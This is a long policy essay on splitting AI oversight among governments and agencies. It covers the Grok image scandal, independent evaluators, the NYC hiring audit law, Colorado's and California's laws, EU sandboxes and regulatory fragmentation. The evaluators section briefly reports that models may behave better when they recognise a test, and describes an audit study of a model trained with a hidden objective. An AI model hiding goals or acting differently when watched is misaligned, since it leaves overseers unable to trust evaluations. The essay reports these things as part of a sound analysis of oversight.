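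The overlap clearly helped. The American federal government had shown little sign of stopping Grok, and on 12 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. Authorities elsewhere had different laws and less reason to favour xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to cut off access, though other governments had more elaborate AI rules. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Several authorities were pressing X at once, so nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

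But the backups worked late and incompletely. None of these authorities had to approve the feature before its release, and Grok had already made most of the images in the estimate by the time X first restricted it. Later in January, Grok still made sexualised pictures for Reuters reporters who told it that the people shown had not consented. Ofcom said that, because of how the law covered chatbots, it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app. A country-by-country block also gives incomplete protection, because a user in one country can make an image of a woman in another.

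The problem was easy to notice because the images were public, so the case tested whether someone would act more than whether someone would notice. A model that gives a few users good advice on making a weapon would leave no such public evidence, and regulators could all overlook it for the same reason.

### How independent AI evaluators are

Specialist evaluators are responsible for finding hidden dangers, and nominally there are several. The American and British government institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards, before the companies released them. Non-profit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for more than one company. The auditors due under the White House accord will provide another check.

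Evaluators all depend on AI developers for access, so the developer largely decides which version of a model they see, for how long, and whether they can read its reasoning. If the developer later releases a version that behaves differently, every evaluator will have tested the wrong one. Auditors who want another contract have a further reason to avoid conflict, and if several developers hire the same firm, one weak method could affect all of their audits.

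Evaluators also share methods. The British institute published Inspect, its software for running tests, in 2024, and other evaluators adopted it. Shared software saves work and lets them check each other's results, but an error in it could affect all their results. Many also use the same public tests, which can't reveal a danger that nobody wrote a test for. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could also mislead all of them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested.

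Evaluators are still partly independent because they have different employers and funding. An institute in London has less to fear from an American president than one in Washington, and a non-profit can publish criticism that a government might withhold. These differences protect against political pressure and timidity, but not against missing information.

Bunn's proposal for nuclear guards would help to measure what remains. He wanted people outside the guard force to design mock attacks that would test how well forces of different sizes performed. Anthropic did something similar with AI in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed, and it could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. This suggests that another team with the same poor access would have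 added little. One model and four teams are too few to show how often evaluators miss the same danger. Repeated trials with many planted faults could show this if the organisers recorded which faults every team missed as well as each team's average score.

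## Local fit and policy experiments

Dividing authority can provide a backup when one regulator fails. It can also help when every regulator does its job, because places and industries can have the different rules they need, and governments can learn from one another's attempts. These last two benefits are separate, since other governments may learn nothing from rules that suit one town perfectly, and they can learn a great deal from a law that failed elsewhere.

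### The cost of one rule for everybody

The economist Wallace Oates made the case for local fit in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He compared a central government that supplies the same level of a public service everywhere with local governments that each choose the level their residents want. Under his decentralisation theorem, if central supply is no cheaper and no area's choice affects outsiders, people are at least as well off with local choice, and usually better off.

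Suppose two regions of equal size are deciding how strictly to regulate some use of AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, one wants a strictness of 2 and the other wants 6. Suppose also that the loss from a wrong rule grows with the square of the error, so being two points off is four times as bad as being one point off. The best uniform rule is 4, which is two points off for each region and gives each a loss of 2² = 4, or 8 in total. Separate rules of 2 and 6 would avoid this loss.

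Now suppose the lenient region's products harm people in the strict one, and a uniform rule would end that harm. Separate rules are better only if the harm is less than 8. If it is 5, they are better by 3, but if it is 12, the uniform rule is better by 4.

In general, if the regions want *a* and *b*, the loss from the best uniform rule is (*a* − *b*)²/2. Regions that wanted 3 and 5 would lose only 2, so even a modest spillover would justify a common rule. Local choice is most valuable where regions disagree strongly and the effects stay within each region. Police use of facial recognition may be such a case. A model that can help someone design a nerve agent is not, since few regions would want a lenient rule and an attack could happen anywhere.

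The disagreement also has to be between regions. If half the people in each region wanted 2 and half wanted 6, each region's best rule would be 4, and separate governments would gain nothing.

A national minimum can keep part of the benefit of local fit. If the minimum is 4, the strict region can still choose 6, so only the lenient region loses, and the total loss drops from 8 to 4. A national maximum of 4 also produces a total loss of 4, but the strict region bears it. The lenient region stays at 2, and its products continue to harm its neighbour.

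Oates assumed that a central government would treat everybody alike. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped this assumption in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (2003), since a national legislature can give different districts different things. A national AI regulator could likewise write strict rules for hospitals and loose ones for homework tutors, though it would need to know enough about both. In Besley and Coate's model, the drawback of central control is that districts share the cost of public goods, so representatives use the legislature to favour their own districts.

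### Regulators who know the industry

Leaving medical AI to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits the rules to an industry rather than a place, because the agency covers the whole United States. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, IDx-DR detected about 87 per cent of cases and cleared about 90 per cent of patients who did not have the condition. FDA staff could judge this trial much as they judge trials of other diagnostic devices, whereas a new general AI regulator would have had to hire or train people to judge it.

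The FDA has also had to adapt procedures that suited devices that stay the same after approval, because developers keep improving software. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

This expertise doesn't help with products that never reach the agency. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool that the FDA had not reviewed, made by the records company Epic, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported in 2021 that it had missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis. Epic had reported better accuracy from other hospitals. A model that works well on one hospital's patients can work badly on another's, so some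 testing has to be local even if one national agency sets the standard.

Two state agencies with industry knowledge regulate robotaxis in California, but local control is disputed. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in its way, but the city had no power to block the decision. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

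On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting information. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise denied holding back the video. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and that December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

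The fire department's complaints eventually changed the rules. A state law passed in 2024 and in force since July 2026 lets emergency officials order driverless cars away from an area, and gives the companies two minutes to redirect them. It also lets police issue a notice to the company when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. San Francisco still cannot license the cars. Its officials knew about the problems in 2023, but the rules took three years to reflect what they knew because the city lacked the power to act on it.

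New local problems keep appearing. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service.

### What a laboratory has to do

The second benefit of divided authority is policy experimentation, which is usually described in terms taken from a 1932 US Supreme Court dissent. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

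For a state to serve as a policy laboratory for others, it has to put its law into effect, and someone has to measure the results against an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Someone then has to publish the findings, including disappointing ones, and other governments have to copy what worked and avoid what didn't.

Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that states would experiment with policy often enough. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), she argued that politicians who want to keep their jobs have reason to let other governments take the risk. Suppose a trial costs the first state $10 million and produces knowledge worth $1 million to each of the 50 states. The country would gain $40 million, but the first state would lose $9 million.

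For AI, her reasoning may predict a shortage of careful evaluations better than a shortage of laws. States have passed hundreds of laws that concern AI, which appears to contradict her. But passing a law costs a legislature little and can win its sponsor attention, whereas a careful evaluation costs money, may embarrass the sponsor and mostly benefits other states.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, describes another problem. In its mathematical model, districts with different preferences choose which policies to try. A district whose policy suits its neighbours can expect them to wait for its results instead of running their own trials. To discourage this, districts choose policies that are too different from one another, which makes each trial less useful to the other districts.

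Their remedy is to leave authority with the districts at first and centralise it once the trials are over. Each district then has a reason to run a good trial of a policy that others could accept, because the winning policy may become the national rule. This reasoning supports neither permanent division nor an immediate national standard. A federal law that displaced state AI laws too early would end the trials before anyone could tell which law should become the national rule. But if states expected Congress never to act, they would have less reason to design laws that other states could use.

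For decades, China has tried out policies locally before adopting them nationally. Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined hundreds of these trials in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). More than 80 per cent took place in areas that were richer than average. Local politicians also put extra effort and money into making the trials succeed, which the country could not reproduce everywhere afterwards. The central government did not fully correct for either distortion, and it overestimated how well policies would work even when it had organised the trials itself and could choose the sites.

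American states choose their own policy experiments, and they increasingly copy states with similar politics. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim traced more than 700 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, a state was most likely to adopt a policy that nearby states already had. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether politically aligned states have adopted it. A successful law in California may therefore have little influence in Texas, though this doesn't prove that legislators ignore evidence, since parties also have different goals.

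Good evidence can go unused even without party conflict. DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested versions after only 27 per cent of the trials, and the strength of the results made little difference. Cities were far more likely to adopt a change if they had already been sending that kind of message before the trial.

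Other studies are more encouraging. Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to imitate children's health insurance programmes that had increased coverage among poor children. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters help collect taxes, and their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But the finding was simple and the policy cheap, which is not true of most AI laws.

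A central government can also require local governments to measure the effects of their policies. In the years before 1996, the American federal government let states depart from its welfare rules if they arranged an evaluation, usually by randomly assigning some families to the old rules and others to the new. These were unusually good policy experiments, but Congress rewrote the programme for the whole country in 1996, when many of the evaluations were still unfinished.

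### New York City's hiring audits

AI laws usually lack the second step, measurement. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception, mainly because people outside the responsible department did the measuring. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited each year for racial and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial products.

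The audits compare selection rates. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law does not require any particular ratio. It relies on publicity, which is supposed to help applicants choose and push employers towards fairer tools.

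Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites, as a job applicant would, for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

Nobody can know how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies can use identical software, and only one of them may need an audit. An employer without a published audit may have no tool, a tool outside the law's scope, an audit that is hard to find on its website, or no intention of complying. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

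The law also gave employers reasons not to publish bad audit results. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year, but a published audit that revealed bias could help someone win a discrimination suit for much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent were above 0.8. These results offer little reassurance, because employers with bad results may have withheld them, much as Chinese officials avoided trials in struggling areas.

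Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, erasing the record researchers would need to see whether bias was falling. Most audits looked acceptable under the rule of thumb, but many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the tools could often have failed the test if those applicants had fared differently.

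The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

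Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists that academics and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Each had published an audit, so the city had checked only employers that were at least trying to comply, and it had relied on volunteers to find them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Without such a process, the department is unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance even if it exists. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to look for violations, whereas the comptroller thought it did.

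The law may still have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers that stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. If many did so, a low number of audits could partly reflect less automated hiring. It is unclear whether that was good for applicants, because human recruiters discriminate too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

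Legislators learned more from New York's experiment about drafting such a law than about bias. A legislature that wants to copy it now knows to define which tools are covered instead of leaving that to employers, to keep every audit in one public place, and to assign someone to look for missing audits.

### Colorado's experiment that never started

Colorado passed a much broader act in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to take care to prevent discrimination, to assess the risks and to notify the people affected. It is often described as the first comprehensive state AI law. It never took effect, so other states could not learn from it how such a law works in practice.

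Governor Jared Polis criticised the act's "complex compliance regime" on the day he signed it and set up a group to revise it. In August 2025 the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic", according to the complaint that xAI (2026) later filed against him. The legislature met in special session that month but could not agree on a revision, and only postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026.

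xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Among other things, it argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' answers to suit the state's views. The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. It argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested.

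The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators then introduced a replacement on 1 May. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate gave it final approval on 12 May by 34 to 1.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general. A company must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and they can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. The law also defers to specialist regulators by generally treating insurers as compliant if they follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms, and by exempting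 FDA-regulated medical devices from most of its requirements.

The change means that, without risk assessments and notices, the state will have less evidence about which tools companies use and what problems they find. Companies must still keep records for three years, so an investigator could recover some of that evidence, but only by requesting it.

The new law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' different designs.

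| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| When a tool counts | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | It makes the decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Before the decision | A short notice, which can be a prominent public one | A detailed notice that includes the right to opt out |
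| After a bad decision | Explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Access to information, and a human appeal if the business offers no opt-out, with some exceptions |

Suppose a lender's software scores applicants, and a loan officer reads each score alongside the rest of the file and can overrule it. Colorado's law probably covers that lender, but California's rules do not. This is the kind of variation Brandeis had in mind. Researchers could measure how often people in each state demand a human decision and how often the reviewer changes the result. The comparison would be imperfect because the states differ in many other ways, but it would be better than Colorado's current arguments, which are almost entirely about forecasts.

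In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the state had not published a quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding. The request for a cost estimate is fair, but the state would also need to measure the benefits. Otherwise the only figure in the debate would be the cost, which is the one businesses care about.

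Colorado's policy experiment could be delayed again. The April court order protects companies from penalties for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and its wording also covers the replacement law. The case was still pending in late October. If the court hasn't ruled by 1 January, Colorado's law may take effect with nobody able to enforce it.

### How California's law reached New York

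Laws on frontier developers have spread faster than evidence about those laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and asked a group of experts for advice. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the law has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

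New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As passed, the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and planned a new office to oversee developers.

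Hochul and the legislature reached their agreement before SB 53 took effect, so New York could not have been acting on evidence that the law worked. It followed SB 53 for a different and sensible reason, to spare companies two incompatible sets of duties. Uniformity and learning are both good reasons to copy a law, but copying early for uniformity leaves less variation to learn from.

The spread so far also fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding about parties. Illinois has passed a law on the largest developers too, and all three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a transparency bill for frontier developers in 2026, but it failed after the White House opposed it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and White House opposition may explain Utah's result better than its legislators' preferences do.

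Illinois added something new by requiring an independent audit every year, as 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Comparing Illinois with California is a poor test of whether audits make companies safer, because the same few companies have to obey both laws and usually offer the same models in both states. An audit done for Illinois also affects what Californians get, so there is no unaudited group for comparison. Researchers can compare companies' conduct before and after the law, but conduct may change for other reasons, such as the White House accord.

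The effect of these laws is also hard to measure. They aim to prevent disasters that may never happen, so a year without one is little evidence that they work. The number of reported incidents could rise because models become more dangerous or because companies report more honestly. A better measure would be whether companies keep the commitments in their published frameworks, which an auditor could check one by one. California will at least publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents from 2027, as SB 53 requires.

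### Europe's supervised trials

The EU's AI Act tries to build experiments into the law by requiring member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a new AI system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before selling it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ran the first such scheme for financial technology in 2016, and about 70 per cent of EU countries had copied the idea for finance by 2024, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025).

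Governments copied the regulatory sandbox without much evidence. Ahern found little research on whether sandboxes work. Investment in financial technology tended to rise where governments introduced them, but policymakers reported mixed effects on competition. Sandboxes also take a great deal of regulators' time and directly help only the companies admitted.

Some financial regulators relaxed their rules for sandbox participants, so they could see what happened without a rule. The AI Act does not let national authorities waive its requirements in this way, although it protects a company from fines under the Act if the company follows the agreed plan in good faith. An AI sandbox under the Act therefore mainly tests products against the rules. It can show that a requirement is confusing or expensive to meet, but it can hardly show whether people would be worse off without that requirement.

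Ahern worries mainly that national authorities will interpret the same Act differently. Each country wants to attract AI businesses, so companies might engage in "sandbox arbitrage" by choosing the most accommodating regulator. A company can sell across the whole EU once it has met the Act's requirements in one country, so a lenient interpretation in one member state is not an experiment "without risk to the rest", even if supporters of policy laboratories might welcome the variation. The companies that seek out leniency may also be those with the most to hide. Ahern wants to keep the sandboxes national but have the Commission and the AI Board agree on common guidance.

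Companies may also choose not to participate, because the process takes time, exposes trade secrets to a regulator, and gives those that complete it no legal presumption that their product complies. Those that apply will probably be the most confident of passing, which would make the rules look easier to follow than they are.

The Act requires more publication than New York City did. National authorities have to report every year on what they learned from their sandboxes, and publish the report or a summary. But the detailed report on each company becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies have the least reason to release reports of failures, which would be the most useful ones for other regulators.

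## Duplicated rules, conflicting rules and gaps

When many governments try out their own AI laws, companies face many sets of rules. Critics call this a patchwork, a word that covers several problems. Duplication means that a company owes the same duty twice, for example when two agencies require the same pollution figures on two forms. Rules conflict when following one makes another harder or impossible to follow. A mild example is one agency requiring metric units and the other imperial. A gap means that no regulator acts. Duplication and conflict mainly burden companies, while a gap mainly harms the people a rule would have protected.

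### What divided oversight costs companies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measured the first two problems across the American federal government using the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, proposals and notices. Their software sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. For each topic and year, they then calculated each agency's share of the words.

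A topic's fragmentation score is 1 minus the sum of the agencies' squared shares. If one agency writes everything, the score is 0. If one writes 95 per cent and another 5 per cent, it is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or 0.095. If four agencies have equal shares, it is 0.75. Nuclear materials scored below 0.4, one of the lowest results, while freedom of information scored about 0.95, because nearly every agency has to deal with it.

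The economists then scored each listed company by how much of its annual report it devoted to each topic. A company that devoted 60 per cent of its report to a topic scoring 0.4 and the rest to one scoring 0.9 would score 0.6. According to a summary of the published study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the data covered 60,573 company-years. Companies with higher scores had higher overheads and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fewer new companies entered their industries, and small companies were more likely to leave.

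A 2022 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues gives the size of the effects, though the figures may have changed in the journal version. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's score (only 0.027 points) was associated with extra overheads of about one cent per dollar of assets the following year, or roughly $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. Productivity fell slightly, by about 3 per cent of a standard deviation. The company also had about six fewer competitors, compared with a median of 26.

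These results are correlations, but the economists compared each company with itself over time and with others in the same industry and year, and they held the amount of regulation constant. The main results remained when they excluded companies that had changed industry or whose assets had changed by more than 20 per cent. Still, a new danger can hurt companies and prompt several agencies to act at the same time. Fragmentation scores rose by almost 7 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, during the financial crisis and its aftermath. Comparing companies within an industry accounts for a shock that affects them all equally, but not for one that hurts some more than others.

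The study also does not measure whether the rules protected anyone. One of its findings may support divided oversight. Companies with higher scores spent less on lobbying, probably because they could not tell which agency to lobby, so each agency was harder to influence. Another finding was that federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency expanded into topics outside its core expertise, so some overlap may result from officials' ambitions rather than any need for a second regulator.

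To separate the effects of repetition from those of inconsistency, the economists looked at documents that several agencies wrote together. They reasoned that agencies are unlikely to contradict each other in a document they all sign, even if a company still has to answer to each of them. Fragmentation did less harm to companies whose business fell mainly under topics covered by these joint documents. The economists concluded that both repetition and inconsistency are costly, but inconsistency more so.

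This test is indirect because it doesn't check any rules for contradictions. In the draft, the effect on overheads was 0.432 for companies under jointly written topics, only about a fifth less than the average of 0.545. Some of the remaining cost may come from documents that agencies wrote separately on the same topics, so nobody can cleanly separate the cost of repetition from the cost of inconsistency. Writing rules together seems to help, but a company must still deal with both regulators, however well they coordinate.

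The sample included only listed companies regulated by federal agencies, so it left out start-ups and state laws. The results make the complaint about differing state AI laws more believable, but they do not measure how much those differences cost.

### A tax base that several governments share

American local governments often overlap, so a county, a city, a school district and a library district may all tax the same house. Berry (2008), in *Piling On*, found that counties with more overlapping governments had larger local public sectors, by roughly 10 per cent of local revenue. He compared this to overfishing.

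Berry attributed this to the same common-pool problem that gives towns a reason to borrow just before a merger. Each district can please its supporters with services that all taxpayers help fund, and nobody is accountable for the total tax bill.

Tiebout, who co-wrote the 1961 defence of divided government, expected competition among governments to make them more efficient. Berry's finding doesn't refute this, because Tiebout was describing governments that cover separate areas. A family can move to another town, but it can't leave the library district and stay in the school district if both cover the same area. Bigger budgets also don't prove waste, since people who want more services may create more districts to provide them.

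The problem can be solved without abolishing any district. Berry's *Imperfect Union* reports that counties with strong party organisations largely overcame it, presumably because a party that runs candidates for every office gets some of the blame for the whole bill.

Mitchell and Stratmann, in *Wireless Taxes and Fees*, found something similar in a technology industry. Combined federal, state and local taxes on American wireless services were about twice the average retail sales tax, and the two economists blamed the number of authorities taxing the same customers.

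AI regulators draw on a shared resource, even though they aren't funded by taxes on AI. They all need time from the few people in each company who understand a new model well enough to test and explain it. Suppose six regulators each demand a report that takes a company's safety team a week. The team loses six weeks, though each regulator sees only the week its own report took. A rich developer can hire more lawyers for the paperwork, but it can't quickly hire more people who know the model. A start-up may be unable to afford either. The comparison with taxation is an analogy, and no measured effect comparable to Berry's 10 per cent supports it.

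### What the cost estimates count

Many of the figures in the debate about state AI laws come from other debates, such as the one about privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

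*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates, from data on occupations and tasks, that American employers spent $239 billion in 2014 on staff time to comply with government rules of every kind. The think tank's figure for privacy alone is more than 40 per cent of that, though the comparison is rough because prices had risen since 2014 and the think tank also counted productivity that companies would lose if they could use less data. A single federal law with the same requirements would cause that productivity loss too.

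A regulator that wants to issue rules has the opposite incentive and may underestimate their cost. The California Privacy Protection Agency first estimated that its package on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. After it narrowed the rules in 2025, its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. The number of states with such rules had not changed, so the whole saving came from narrowing the rules. The agency also estimated how much its rules would save by preventing cybercrime, but it put no comparable figure on the benefit of fairer decisions about jobs or loans.

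European estimates led to a similar dispute. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the same American think tank, used figures from a study the European Commission had paid for to estimate that the proposed AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The researchers who had worked on that study objected that the centre had applied the cost of high-risk systems to all spending on AI and assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work.

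None of these figures measures the cost of differences between state AI laws, which is the cost of complying with all the laws minus the cost of complying with one equally strict law. If one law costs a company $1 million and ten similar laws together cost it $1.4 million, the differences cost $400,000. The full $1.4 million includes $1 million that the company would also spend under an equally strict national law. An estimate of $10 million would be based on the assumption that the company starts from nothing in every state. A complete account would also include the benefits of any extra protection some states provide.

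### Two deadlines for one incident

Opponents of state AI laws also cite the number of bills, which passed 1,000 in 2025. But the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that states adopted that year. Many of these concern subjects such as fake images or the state's own use of AI, so a given company may have no duties under them. Even when two laws apply to the same company, it can often comply with both.

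California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to report serious incidents. California usually allows 15 days, and New York allows 72 hours. Suppose both laws are in force and cover the same incident. If both periods start when the developer discovers it, the developer can satisfy both states by sending each a report within 72 hours.

The two laws duplicate each other but don't conflict, because neither forbids what the other requires. The duplication still burdens the developer, which has to send two reports and have lawyers check two definitions of an incident. The stricter deadline also leaves it 12 fewer days to establish the facts, so its first report may contain more errors. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this overlap does little to support the complaint that state laws crush start-ups.

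True contradictions are harder to find, but recorded job interviews might produce one. Since 2020 Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse applicants' videos to delete a video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Colorado's new law on automated decisions requires companies to keep records for three years. If someone in Colorado applies by video for a job based in Illinois and then asks for deletion, both laws could apply, and the employer could not obey both if Colorado's records had to include the video. A court might remove the conflict by deciding that notes on the decision satisfy Colorado's law, but until then the employer would have to pay for legal advice and still be unsure how to comply.

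### When many regulators could act

Having more regulators can also lead to less regulation. Buzbee uses the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that many regulators could tackle but none does, and attributes their inaction to their incentives. Voters are unlikely to blame any one regulator for a problem that several share. A regulator that does act is less likely to be able to claim the credit, and decisions by other regulators, which it can't control, may make its rule ineffective. Doing nothing is therefore the safest choice for each regulator, even if they all agree that somebody should act.

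Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that stopping some harm is worth 20 to every regulator, whoever stops it, and that the one that acts gives up 10 to do it. A lone regulator would always act, because it gains 10. Two regulators would each prefer the other to act. If they can't coordinate, in the game's standard solution each waits half the time. Acting then brings a regulator 20 − 10 = 10, and waiting brings it 20 × 0.5 = 10, so neither has a reason to change. In 25 per cent of cases both wait and the harm continues.

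With five regulators, each waits 84 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in 42 per cent of cases. Adding regulators makes failure more likely here because each expects another to do the job, as Sagan's guards did.

The model assumes that the regulators all benefit equally and can't talk to each other. If one of them would get most of the blame for a disaster, it has a stronger reason to act. A regulator may also act if the problem is visible and popular to fix, which helps to explain why so many authorities moved against Grok's sexualised images within a few weeks. Politicians have much less to gain from fixing a hidden flaw in an AI model.

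General-purpose models are prone to this kind of neglect because they don't belong to any one sector. The same flaw in training could lead to bad medical advice, insecure software and unfair loan decisions. A medical regulator can act on a medical device and a banking regulator on a bank, but neither is responsible for the underlying model. If the medical regulator persuaded the developer to fix the flaw, much of the benefit would go to people outside medicine.

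The EU dealt with this while negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal mainly sorted AI by its uses. After ChatGPT appeared, the negotiators created a separate regime for general-purpose models. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, Uuk sees this as evidence that European lawmakers could adapt, though he thinks the real test is whether the Commission uses its new powers. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The change at least made clear that the Commission is responsible for general-purpose models.

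### Models that stay inside the company

Many AI rules apply only once a company sells or releases a product. A developer can use a model for its own work long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment and describes research on new AI as one of its most consequential uses. A model used this way may have access to sensitive servers and run with fewer safeguards, and there are no customers to notice if something goes wrong.

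Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, meaning they make it available in the EU for the first time. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that these definitions together create a loophole. Duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents may not apply if it stays inside the company.

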